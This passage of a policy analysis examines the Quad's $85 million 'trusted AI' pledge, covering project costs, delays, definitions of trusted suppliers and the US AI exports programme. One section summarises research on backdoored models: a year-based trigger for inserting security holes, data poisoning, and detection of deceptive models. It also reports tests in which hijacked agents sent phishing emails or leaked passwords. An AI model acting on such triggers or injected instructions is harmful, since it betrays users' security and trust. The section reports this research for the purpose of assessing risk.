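The cost of training is much harder to estimate. The White House's *Quad Leaders' Summit Fact Sheet* (2023) describes a $5 million US programme, CABLES, that provided advice and training on the security of undersea cables. By September 2024 it had carried out over 1,300 "capacity building trainings" for telecoms officials and executives from 25 countries, according to narendramodi.in's *Fact Sheet* (2024), a copy of the Quad's own list of results. If the $5 million paid for all of these and nothing else, each cost about $3,850,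 and $85 million would pay for about 22,100. But it is only a guess that the $5 million matches these trainings, and a "training" could mean one person's place or a whole workshop, so the real number could easily be several times higher or lower.

The money also has to cover multiple countries and years. The table assumes an equal split among ten countries over three years, which gives each country $8.5 million in total, or about $2.83 million a year.

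| If all the money went on | Assumed price | The whole $85 million | One country's share, each year for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | $2.74 per GPU-hour | 3,540 chips for a year | 118 chips |
| Newest chips | $5.45 per GPU-hour | 1,780 chips for a year | 59 chips |
| AI assistants | $240 per person per year | 354,000 person-years | 11,800 people |
| Training | $3,850 each | 22,100 trainings | 740 trainings |

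The Quad's $85 million is too little to build a data centre. In May 2024 Google said it would invest $2 billion in Malaysia, including its first data centre there. The Quad's pledge is about 4 percent of that, and one country's $8.5 million is less than half of one percent. A donor could still install a few servers at a health ministry, which is all the ministry needs for many purposes.

An equal split would also give countries very different amounts per person. At $2.83 million a year, Palau would receive about $157 for each of its roughly 18,000 people, while Indonesia, with some 285 million people, would receive about one cent per person.

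### The AI pledge beside other Quad sums

The $85 million pledge is fairly large for a Quad technology project. The first, third and fourth figures in the table come from the Australian Foreign Minister's *Factsheet* (2026), which the Quad ministers issued in May. The Palau and cable figures come from narendramodi.in, and the infrastructure figure comes from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

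| Quad activity | Sum |
|---|---|
| AI-ENGAGE, which funds research on AI for farming | Over $6 million |
| A mobile network for Palau | About $20 million |
| Energy technology supply chains | Over $25 million |
| Training for health workers, and tools for emergencies | Over $50 million |
| Access to trusted AI | Over $85 million |
| Undersea cables in the Pacific, committed between the 2023 and 2024 summits | Over $140 million |
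| Critical minerals | Up to $20 billion |
| Infrastructure, announced in 2022 | Over $50 billion in five years |

The sums for farming, energy and health total about $81 million, slightly less than the AI pledge. The comparison is rough because all of the figures are minimums and the ministers did not say how many years each one covered.

The two figures in billions are of a different kind, because the minerals figure includes private money and the infrastructure figure covers "financing and assistance", much of which recipients would presumably have to repay. At $50 billion over five years, the Quad countries would provide $85 million about every three days. The AI pledge would look trivial beside totals like these, but a $5 million grant may be worth more to a small health ministry than a far larger loan for a port.

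### Three projects from the Hiroshima summit

The Quad leaders' announcements in Hiroshima on 20 May 2023 included Palau's network, AI-ENGAGE and the cable partnership. These projects' progress since then is the best guide to how quickly the Quad SI Accelerator might produce results.

| Project | Time from the announcement | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Palau's mobile network | 33 months to choose suppliers | Due to be fully working by the end of March 2027 |
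| AI-ENGAGE | 28 months to start research | Research due to run until September 2028 |
| Undersea cables | 29 months to Tuvalu's first cable, 39 months to the last of the planned connections | Connections complete, about eight months late |

If the Accelerator moves at the speed of AI-ENGAGE, its first projects will begin in early 2029. Such a delay would harm an AI project more than a cable project. A cable designed in 2023 still works well in 2026, but developers replace AI models within months, so a project whose contract named a particular model at the planning stage would probably deliver an obsolete one.

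### Palau's mobile network

Palau's network dated from 2017 and was over capacity in Koror and Airai, the country's most crowded states. The Quad's leaders promised in Hiroshima to replace it using Open RAN, with radio equipment from a mix of makers. A month later, on 21 June 2023, the US Trade and Development Agency (USTDA) signed a grant with the state-owned operator, the Palau National Communications Corporation (PNCC). USTDA pays for planning infrastructure projects abroad and tries to win work on them for American companies.

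PNCC would use the $870,000 grant to hire an American firm as its adviser. USTDA's invitation to bidders described a three-phase plan. PNCC would first replace the core, the central computers that route calls and data, and try Open RAN at a few sites. It would then replace the equipment at up to 54 existing sites, and finally add about 61 new ones.

In July 2025, the Quad's foreign ministers promised to apply the "lessons learned" from the Open RAN deployment in Palau, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *2025 Quad Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2025). PNCC did not announce its suppliers until 20 February 2026, when the network was already under construction. The ministers may have meant lessons from the planning, but a reader could easily have concluded that Palau already had its new network. Similar claims about the Accelerator will need checking with the people meant to use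 the AI.

The network also mixes suppliers less than the original idea suggested. Nokia, a Finnish company, is supplying both the core and the whole nationwide radio network, according to PNCC (2026), which calls this "a pragmatic approach to Open RAN principles". PNCC says it avoided being locked in to one vendor by buying the system in modules. USTDA calls the project the first commercial deployment of Open RAN equipment in the Pacific islands. Both descriptions could be fair if Nokia's equipment allows PNCC to add another maker's radios later. For now, other companies mostly supply other parts of the system, such as servers from Dell, text messaging from Openmind Networks and SIM cards from Giesecke+Devrient.

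By September 2024 the Quad had committed about $20 million to Palau's new network, or about $1,100 for each person in the country. PNCC lists the US Treasury's Capital Projects Fund, the US Department of the Interior and Australia's Department of Home Affairs as the sources of funding. It does not list India or Japan, though it describes the project as sponsored by the Quad's members. Congress created the Capital Projects Fund in 2021, two years before the Hiroshima summit, so at least some of the money came from an existing program. Palau is still getting the network, which is a reason not to dismiss the AI pledge if part of it turns out to come from existing budgets.

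### Farm research under AI-ENGAGE

AI-ENGAGE, which pays for research that uses AI, robots and sensors to help farmers, is closer in subject to the new pledge. The four countries' science agencies signed an agreement on it on 5 August 2024, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) article *AI-ENGAGE encourages collaboration on emerging technologies and agriculture*. That was more than 14 months after the announcement, and researchers then had until January 2025 to apply.

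The agencies chose six of the 46 proposals. The work began on 1 October 2025 and will last three years, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST, 2026). JST announced this in February 2026, more than four months after the research had started. The Accelerator could also be funding projects for some time before outsiders hear of them.

In September 2024 the leaders announced more than $7.5 million in funding opportunities, but the awards came to about 15 percent less. NSF later put its own contribution at about $2.4 million and the other three countries' combined contribution at $4 million. The difference may be harmless, since the $7.5 million was the amount researchers could apply for and the agencies had expected to fund between five and seven projects. NSF's contribution is six times the $400,000 that each American team could request, which suggests that the agency did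 not cut individual grants.

The four agencies ran AI-ENGAGE without a common fund. NSF organised one review for all the proposals, and each agency paid its own country's researchers. Australia, though, offered no direct funding and told its researchers to apply to existing grant programmes, according to NSF's *Special Guidelines for Submitting Joint Proposals under the Quad AI-ENGAGE Collaborative Research*. The Accelerator could copy this arrangement quite easily. The governments would avoid a long argument about who holds the money, and applicants would still face only one competition.

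But a university in Fiji or Indonesia gains little when each agency pays its own researchers. Every team had to include researchers from at least three Quad countries, and the benefit to other countries depends on whether the results reach them. A team led by Iowa State University is making a phone app and chatbot that identify crop pests and diseases, which a farmer in Vietnam might well use. Another, led by Purdue University, is developing robots that look for disease in apple orchards, which seems less useful across most of the tropics. Others are working on corn and rice, soybeans, wheat, and a group of crops that includes tomatoes and strawberries. If the Accelerator spent its money this way, the four governments could report $85 million of AI assistance to the region while giving most of it to their own universities.

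### Undersea cables in the Pacific

The cable partnership has the best results of the three. In September 2024 the leaders said investments by Quad partners would help all Pacific island countries get a main cable connection by the end of 2025. Tuvalu switched on its first cable on 24 October 2025, according to Devpolicy's *The Tuvalu Vaka Cable* (2025). Until then the country had relied on satellite links, which were very expensive and failed in heavy rain.

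The East Micronesia Cable, which is about 2,250 km long and connects Nauru, Tarawa in Kiribati and Kosrae in the Federated States of Micronesia, took longer. Its operators expected it to be ready in November 2025, according to Island Times' *Kosrae Nauru Kiribati subsea cable set to start operating by November*. The Japanese company NEC (2026) did not announce until May 2026 that it had finished construction and handed over the cable. Later that month the Quad ministers gave 2026 as the date for connecting the Pacific and did not mention the earlier deadline. Nauru's link to Guam went live on 24 June, according to Island Times' *Naoero’s east Micronesia cable goes live, ending reliance on satellite internet* (2026) (Naoero is another name for Nauru).

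On 1 September Australia announced that, for the first time, every member of the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political grouping, had an undersea cable connection. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Landmark six-nation partnership delivers East Micronesia Cable* (2026) puts the cost at A$135 million, of which Australia paid about A$65 million. At 70 US cents to the Australian dollar, the total is about US$95 million, the same price that VOA's *Japan, Australia, US to Fund Undersea Cable Connection in Micronesia* gave in 2023. The project was late but apparently kept to its budget. The cable serves just over 100,000 people and cost more than the minimum the Quad has promised for AI in the entire region.

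The Quad deserves only part of the credit. Planners first proposed the East Micronesia Cable in 2017, and the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank led the work. The island governments halted it in 2021 after the United States objected to a Chinese company's involvement. Japan, Australia and the United States then offered to pay, and the project restarted in 2023. Tuvalu's cable cost US$56 million, according to the Cable Connectivity and Resilience Centre's *Tuvalu leads way protecting its first undersea cable*, and Australia contributed up to US$37 million. New Zealand, Taiwan and Google, which are not Quad members, also supported it. India funded neither cable but had commissioned a study of how the region could repair its cables.

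Cables are also easier to judge than AI assistance, because it is clear whether a cable carries traffic. Another part of the partnership is more like the Accelerator. In July 2024 Australia set up the Cable Connectivity and Resilience Centre, with more than A$18 million over four years, to advise governments on cable policy and train their officials. The centre is helping Tuvalu write a plan to protect its new cable. Even if the advice is excellent, it will be hard to tell whether it has worked until something threatens the cable, such as a ship's anchor. Much of the AI money is likely to go on similar advice, so the finished cables are weaker evidence for the Accelerator than they first appear.

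### Whether small grants bring in larger sums

The Indo-Pacific has over 4 billion people, so the Quad's $85 million comes to about two cents per person. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that this will change who uses AI or what they use it for. The usual reply is that a small grant can pay for the studies, designs and legal work that banks and companies want to see before they risk their own money. USTDA describes its work as early technical preparation that helps projects attract finance.

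In Palau, USTDA gave an $870,000 grant for a study, and a little over a year later the Quad had committed about $20 million to the project, roughly 23 times as much. The study did not persuade the Quad leaders to take part, because they had announced the project in Hiroshima before USTDA signed the grant. The funders that PNCC names are all government bodies. Palau is therefore evidence that a small grant can prepare a larger public project, but it shows very little about private investment.

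The grant seems to have influenced how PNCC spent the money. PNCC says USTDA's support helped it design the buying process and evaluate the bids, and USTDA says the choice of suppliers followed from the study. Three of those suppliers are American. For a donor that wants its own companies to do well, this influence may be the main reason to pay for the early stages. Such funding could also help the recipient, because an operator with 134 employees cannot easily compare bids for a national network by itself.

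Tuvalu is a more complicated case. In October 2023 USTDA paid for a feasibility study of a 15,900 km Central Pacific Cable between Guam and American Samoa, which could serve up to 12 island countries, according to SubTel Forum. Two years later Tuvalu got a cable, which Devpolicy links to Google's decision to include the country in its Central Pacific Connect system. Private money was involved, but Google lays cables across the Pacific for its own traffic and might have done this without the American study. SubTel Forum also describes Tuvalu's part as entirely grant-funded. Governments may have paid to connect a country too small to be profitable to a large system that a company was already building, which is nearly the reverse of the usual argument that public money attracts private investment.

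USTDA has since agreed to fund a similar study for the Marshall Islands' mobile network (Pham, *US funds study to modernise Marshall Islands' mobile network*). It will be a better test than Palau if a bank or company pays for part of the construction. At the price of the Palau grant, $85 million would pay for 97 such studies, far more than the region could use. A tenth of the pledge would be enough for a serious programme of preparation, if investors were waiting for the results.

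Investors are likely to be interested only where somebody will pay for the service. The US government's development bank lent $250 million to Tata Power Solar and $500 million to First Solar for solar manufacturing in India, and both companies had panels to sell. A regional data centre or a telecoms operator could make a similar case, because it has paying customers. The nurse's note-taking tool earns nothing for the clinic, even if it saves her an hour a day. There, the larger sum that follows a small grant has to come from the health ministry, which must pay every year for the subscription or for the technician who looks after the server.

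## What "trusted AI" means in Quad documents

The Quad governments have not defined "trusted AI" in any of their main technology texts since 2021. The Manila statement, as published on the Australian Prime Minister's website, uses "trusted" twice to describe AI and once to describe communications infrastructure, but the only term it explains is "Super Intelligence". News reports of the Atlanta statement do not mention a definition of "trusted" either. A health ministry with a model in mind has to guess whether the model would qualify, and the best guide is how the four governments have used the word before.

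### Trustworthy AI and trusted suppliers

An AI product can be trustworthy without coming from a trusted supplier, or the reverse. Buyers judge whether a product is trustworthy by how it performs in tests of things like reliability, security and fairness, whoever made it. Whether they trust the supplier depends mainly on who owns the company and which government has power over it.

The best-known descriptions of trustworthy AI come from the OECD and NIST, the US standards agency. Under the OECD's 2019 principles, AI should benefit people, respect human rights, work safely and securely, and be open enough for people to understand and challenge its results. Somebody should also be accountable for it. NIST's risk framework of January 2023 lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: it is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable;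 protective of privacy; and fair.

A ministry could check several of these on the nurse's note-taking tool. It might compare the written records of 300 patients with recordings of what she dictated, and count the errors separately for patients who speak a minority language. Accountability is harder to test, because a ministry in Vanuatu cannot easily find out who in California or Hangzhou would be responsible for a mistake.

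All four Quad governments have accepted principles of this kind. India is not an OECD member, but it endorsed principles based on the OECD's at the G20 summit in June 2019.

The idea of a trusted supplier comes mostly from the argument over Huawei and 5G networks. In August 2018 Australia decided to exclude companies "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" from its 5G networks. In May 2019 officials from more than 30 countries met in Prague, and the Czech hosts published the non-binding Prague Proposals. These recommend that governments consider whether another country could influence a supplier, taking into account how that country is governed and whether it has agreements with the buyer's country on security or data protection.

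India turned a similar idea into a rule. Since June 2021, its telecoms operators have had to get new equipment from sources the government has designated as trusted, though they could keep the equipment they already had. A committee under the deputy national security adviser decides which sources qualify. None of these three texts named China, but Huawei was soon excluded from Australia's 5G networks.

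### From phone networks to AI

The Quad leaders' first joint text on technology, *Quad Principles on Technology Design, Development, Governance, and Use* (Biden, Morrison and colleagues, September 2021), mixed the two ideas. The leaders expected suppliers to be "trustworthy, transparent, and accountable in their practices", a standard any company could try to meet. They also wanted close cooperation on supply chains with partners "who share our values", which depends on the country. And they supported fair competition "in which the best technical solutions succeed". A buyer can't follow all of this advice if the best product comes from a country with different values. The Hindu noted that the leaders had not mentioned China, but that its presence "loomed large" in the principles.

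The leaders did not use the word "trusted" in 2021. Since then, the four governments have applied it to the following things.

| Quad text | What the governments called "trusted" |
|---|---|
| Ministers' statement, July 2024 | A telecoms network |
| Wilmington texts, September 2024 | "Technology solutions", chiefly Open RAN |
| Principles for digital public infrastructure, September 2024 | Public digital systems |
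| Ministers' statement, July 2025 | Nothing |
| Fact sheet, July 2025 | Information and communications infrastructure |
| Ministers' statement, May 2026 | Partnerships, infrastructure, undersea cables, backup connections, collaboration, networks, and "stakeholders" in medicine supply |
| Factsheet, May 2026 | The companies chosen for Palau's mobile network |
| Atlanta statement, October 2026 | AI |
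| Manila statement, November 2026 | AI and communications infrastructure |

The early uses are nearly all about telecoms. In 2024 the Quad ministers wrote of a "trusted, secure and robust telecommunications network" and, in the same sentence, of promoting supplier diversification. Two months later, in the Wilmington declaration, the leaders said they were expanding their work on "trusted technology solutions" and discussed Open RAN immediately afterwards.

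Quad leaders used a different phrase at the time, supporting efforts to achieve "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in the Wilmington fact sheet, which narendramodi.in reproduces. They took the wording from a UN resolution, and it also appears in the title of a US executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Biden signed the order in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

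The ministers did not use the word "trusted" in the Quad's joint statement of July 2025. In the fact sheet from the same meeting, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they promised to advance "secure and trusted" communications infrastructure "while expanding our work on artificial intelligence", so AI was still a separate subject. By May 2026 they used the word often, but had not yet applied it to AI. In the joint statement published by the Australian Foreign Minister, they wanted closer partnership at every level of technology, from minerals and factories to chips and "trusted networks", but they applied the word only to the networks. The plainest use is in the factsheet, also from the Australian Foreign Minister, which mentions "the successful selection of trusted suppliers" for Palau. The main supplier was Nokia, so a trusted supplier does not have to come from a Quad country.

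In Quad documents, "trusted AI" most likely means AI from trusted suppliers. The governments had used "trusted" to describe phone networks and the companies that build them, but in 2024 they used "trustworthy" to describe the qualities of AI itself. The ministers' praise for Pax Silica, the supply chain coalition, in the same passage of the Atlanta statement also supports this reading.

There is some evidence that "trusted" does not always refer to who sold a system. The Quad's 2024 principles for digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments) call for laws and policies to ensure that systems are "safe, secure, trusted and transparently governed". That phrase describes how a government runs a system, whoever sold it. Officials drafting these texts may also sometimes add "trusted" just because it sounds good. For example, it is hard to say what test a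 "trusted stakeholder" in the medicine supply would have to pass.

The four governments came closer to a common standard on 15 November, two days before the Manila summit, when they and six other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration (The Hitavada, *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains*, 2026). The declaration includes a shared framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure in AI supply chains. Such a framework would help officials decide what to protect, but a clinic would still need to know which models it may buy.

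### "Super Intelligence" and its footnote

The US government changed its name for AI only a month before the Atlanta meeting. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump called for official documents to use the term "super intelligence". He signed an executive order a week later. Federal agencies must now use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt.

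Trump had argued at the UN that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He also held a poll on his social network, Truth Social, where "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The two explanations are compatible, since a president who wants the public to like a technology has a reason to drop a name that sounds fake.

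Even some US federal agencies had not adopted the term and were still writing "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). On 4 December Trump defended the new name as "much more accurate", though he added that the technology might sometimes be "too super".

The order gives SI the same definition that US law already gives AI, Stanciuc reported. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Even a phone app that recognises blight on a tomato leaf qualifies. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress.

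In AI research, however, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, according to Giella. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word popular, used it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. Researchers who warn about superintelligence worry that people could lose control of such a machine. The Quad SI Accelerator is unrelated to that concern, and it could spend its whole budget on translation software, which is not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

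The other three governments dealt with the American term in a footnote, which the leaders repeated in Manila: "In Australia, India, and Japan, 'Super Intelligence' refers to 'artificial intelligence.'" This allowed all four to issue one text while three kept their usual term. Indian journalists could also keep using it. Jha, for example, wrote of "trusted Artificial Intelligence" in his report from Atlanta.

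The footnote does not cover the countries meant to receive the help, but a ministry in Vanuatu can safely read "SI" as "AI". Some countries in the region have already encountered the term. In early October, the United States and 16 other countries, including Japan and Indonesia, endorsed an initiative to use "Super Intelligence" in scientific research, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026).

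Anyone tracing the $85 million should search for both terms. American programmes that began before the order can keep their old names, as the Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project has, while newer ones may appear only under SI.

### Why a buyer might judge AI by its supplier

The case for the supplier test starts with governments' power over companies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Huawei has long denied that Chinese law could force it to put backdoors in its products. But a company in China has few ways to publicly contest a secret demand, and a foreign buyer might never learn of it.

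If the nurse's clinic sends its recordings to a company that has received such a demand, the company could copy patient files for the intelligence service. It could also alter the model to give worse answers on some subject or to some users, or stop serving the country during a dispute over fishing grounds.

The clinic could test the service for months and still not rule out any of this. A service that kept patient files private during the tests could start copying them afterward, and a foreign government could order it suspended the next year.

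An altered model is also hard to detect, because a developer can train it to behave normally until a particular signal appears in its input. In January 2024, researchers led by the AI company Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Trying every possible signal would be hopeless. If a trigger consists of four words in a particular order, from a vocabulary of 50,000 words:

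- 50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = about 6 billion billion possible triggers
- at a million tests a second, about 200,000 years to try them all

Testers have better methods than this. In April 2024 Anthropic found that a fairly simple check of a model's internal activity could detect when deceptive models it had built for testing were about to misbehave. The check requires access to the model's weights, so it is easier to use on an open-weight Chinese model than on a closed American one. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for, so it is unclear how well the method would work against a competent intelligence service.

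There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has planted a trigger of this kind. The supplier test is for buyers who don't want to take the risk that one might. It does not protect them from outsiders who tamper with a supplier's training data. In October 2025, Anthropic and two British institutes reported that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a trigger in models of several sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, but someone who doesn't work for the developer could write such documents, and could plausibly target an American model from anywhere.

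### The American tests of DeepSeek

The US government's own tests of Chinese models are a good example of what testing can find. At the end of September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The testers downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on their own servers, so the results apply to the models and provide little evidence about how DeepSeek's app handles data.

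| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How often an AI agent obeyed malicious instructions meant to divert it from its task | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to obey as the American models |
| Answers to plainly malicious requests after a common trick to get round the model's safeguards | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent, the American models 8 percent |
| Repetition of misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as often in DeepSeek's models |
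| Cost of similar performance on 13 benchmarks | One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best |

The first result matters most for a ministry that wants an agent, a model that can act for the user by opening files or sending emails. In CAISI's simulations, some of the diverted agents sent phishing emails or gave away passwords. The nurse's tool would be at much less risk if it could only turn her speech into a form.

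These are serious weaknesses, but they look like the results of weak safety training. CAISI did not find a hidden function that served the Chinese state. The tests also support the trustworthy AI approach, because they produced numbers that a buyer can compare between products, and a developer can fix the faults. A Chinese company might well bring the 94 percent down to 8, but it could not change the Chinese law that applies to it.

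In November 2025, CrowdStrike, an American security company, found serious security flaws in about 19 percent of the code it asked DeepSeek's R1 model to write. The figure rose to 27 percent when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Testers could find this difference only because someone had thought to mention Tibet in a request for code. CrowdStrike thought the increase was probably an accidental effect of training the model to follow Beijing's political line.

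CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro was mostly about capability and cost. It put the model about eight months behind the leading American models, but found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The 2025 finding on cost is therefore out of date, and the security results from that year may be too.

CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American AI abroad. When the 2025 results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used them to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. American AI is also foreign to a ministry in Jakarta, so the same argument would apply to it. The department's interest in promoting American AI does not make the measurements wrong, and other researchers can download the same model weights and repeat many of the tests.

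### Open weights and American law

Supporters of open-weight models object that most of the supplier argument does not apply to such models. A mobile network operator depends on the equipment maker for years for spare parts, software updates and visiting engineers, whereas a ministry that has downloaded a model's weights may never deal with the developer again.

Running the model on a server with no internet connection removes two of the three dangers, reading data and cutting off service. Any hidden trigger would still be in the weights, and the harm it could do depends on what the model is used for. A nurse who reads each record before saving it would catch many errors, while an agent that controls part of the power grid might act before anybody noticed. The ministry will also want a newer model in a year or two, and each download brings the same risk. Still, the objection is a good one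 for simple uses on a closed network, and a rule written for radio masts would not account for it.

The other common objection is that Washington has power over American companies as well. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American cloud company must hand over data it controls in response to a valid US warrant, even if the data is stored abroad. Under a 1977 emergency law, the president can bar American companies from dealing with particular foreign countries, organisations or people.

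Defenders of the supplier test reply that American companies can resist their government more than Chinese companies can. In 2016 Apple publicly refused to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. A Chinese company would be unlikely to do this. But American courts and laws protect foreigners abroad from surveillance much less than they protect Americans. They would also do little to protect a ministry abroad if the president lawfully ordered a company to stop serving it.

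The supplier test works best for a country that expects to stay on good terms with the supplier's government. Japan and Australia have treaties with Washington and can reasonably assume this. India has no such treaty and had a tariff dispute with the United States as recently as last year. In early 2025 its finance ministry told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices because both could put confidential documents at risk. The rule concerned where data goes and treated the American and Chinese products alike.

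### Four cases

Particular systems make the difference between the two senses clearer. The results in the table are inferences, because the Quad governments have not published a rule.

| System | Is it trustworthy AI? | Does it come from trusted suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese open-weight model on an Indian server | Yes, if it does well in tests of the actual job | The server does, the model does not |
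| An American model on Huawei chips | Probably, if it is trustworthy on other chips | The model does, the chips do not |
| A national model adapted from a Chinese one | Yes, if the adapted version does well in tests | It depends on whether the original developer counts |
| An American service that Washington can suspend | Probably, except that it might stop | Yes |

In January 2025 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's open-weight models on Indian servers to address privacy concerns. A few days later Australia banned DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government systems. If each donor runs its own projects under the Accelerator's name, India might pay for a system that Australia would refuse to fund. With a common fund, they would have to agree, and officials would probably find it safest to exclude Chinese models altogether.

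The American company OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, and a data centre could adapt one to run on Huawei's processors. The weights would be the same as on Nvidia's chips, so the answers should be nearly the same, though a careful operator would repeat the tests. US export rules are the bigger problem. In May 2025 the US Department of Commerce warned that using certain Huawei AI chips could break those rules, because Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology and without a licence. A recipient that already owned such chips might have to buy new ones before it could take part in an American project, even to run an American model.

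AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, builds the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. In November 2025 it released a version based on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which its engineers had trained further on text from the region. For a clinic in Indonesia, the adapted model may well be better than an American one trained on much less text in the local language.

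The supplier test gives no clear answer here. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration with the four Quad members, so a rule against any model built on Chinese weights would exclude a model from one of their partners. But if only the last developer counts, a company could make any Chinese model acceptable by training it a little more. The experiments with triggers suggest that even a lot of further training might not remove a trigger planted earlier. A workable rule would have to require developers to disclose which model they started from and limit the uses of adapted Chinese models, perhaps allowing them for clinic notes but not in power stations.

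A leading American model would probably do well on most of NIST's characteristics, and the Quad would almost certainly accept its developer. A recipient could still lose the service for political reasons, including a suspension ordered by Washington. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned it. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court in Delhi.

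A clinic cannot remove this risk by choosing a better American company, because the same government has power over all of them. It can keep a small open-weight model on a laptop as a backup and have the nurses practise with it once or twice a year. The backup would make more mistakes, but the clinic could keep writing its records during the legal dispute.

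## How the pledge relates to US efforts to export American AI

On 16 November 2026, the day before the Quad leaders met in Manila, the US Department of Commerce made its first selections under the American AI Exports Program, picking 33 groups of companies to sell American AI abroad with the government's help. The Quad money could easily support such sales, for example by paying for the advice and training a health ministry needs before it signs a contract, and part of the American share probably will. But the four governments have published no term requiring recipients to buy American products, and Japan and India have good reasons to refuse one.

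### How the American AI Exports Program works

Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in Executive Order 14320 of 23 July 2025 and gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to set it up. The department announced the launch on 21 October, the last day allowed, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Two of the order's aims, quoted by the computer security news site CyberScoop, are to have American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide and to "secure our continued technological dominance". Officials now call the programme the American SI Exports Program, using Trump's new name for AI.

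The International Trade Administration, the part of the Department of Commerce that promotes exports, set out the detailed rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). From 1 April to 30 June 2026, it invited companies to apply as "pre-set" consortia, which are standing teams with a complete AI system to sell. Applicants did not need a buyer yet.

A complete, or "full-stack", package has five layers: hardware (including cloud services), data tools, models, security and applications. A consortium must be able to supply all five, but customers don't have to buy them all. Salesforce, an American business software company, leads one of the 33 consortia. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), the company's package runs on Salesforce's own cloud architecture, with data tools from Informatica and AI agents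 that use models from Salesforce or other companies.

The International Trade Administration also set rules on nationality, which vary by layer.

| Part of the package | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Lead company | It must be American, and the US subsidiary of a foreign company does not qualify |
| Hardware | The department presumes that a package has enough US content if the share is at least 51 percent by value |
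| Models | The owner must be at least 51 percent American, or a company that meets this test must adapt, secure and support an open-weight model |
| Data tools, security and applications | Foreign companies can supply these, except those from a "country of concern" |
| All members, subcontractors and local partners | None can come from a country of concern, a group that includes China and Russia |

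The hardware test may be hard to pass because it counts value from manufacturing in the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. The department can approve a package below the 51 percent threshold or reject one above it.

The department checks that a proposal is complete, then consults the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The Commerce Secretary makes the final decision, based on whether the package would serve the US national interest. There is no points system or fixed number of places. Applicants have a stronger case if they want to sell in a country where buyers are choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern.

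Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026) reports that this was three times as many as officials had expected, and that some officials warned the Commerce and State departments were short of staff. Commerce had hoped to decide within 60 days of finding a proposal complete. For companies that applied on the last day, that would have meant a decision by about mid-September, so the November announcement came roughly two months late.

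Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the 33 consortia, and several lead more than one, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Each package now goes on what the department calls a "menu", which American diplomats and trade officials can show to foreign buyers. The companies also get priority when they apply for export licences or ask federal agencies for finance, but they do not get a contract or a guaranteed licence or loan.

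It is unclear how many extra sales this will produce. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* against using the programme to approve deals that the industry would pursue anyway. The list of winners partly supports their worry, since it includes Microsoft, which most governments already know. A smaller security company might gain much more from an ambassador's help.

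A second route opened to applicants on 30 November. Companies can now form an "on-demand" consortium for a single deal and supply only the layers it needs. This suits the projects the Quad is likely to support. For example, a clinic that wants a note-taking tool needs a model and an application, but not a consortium that also sells data centres.

### Which US agencies can pay

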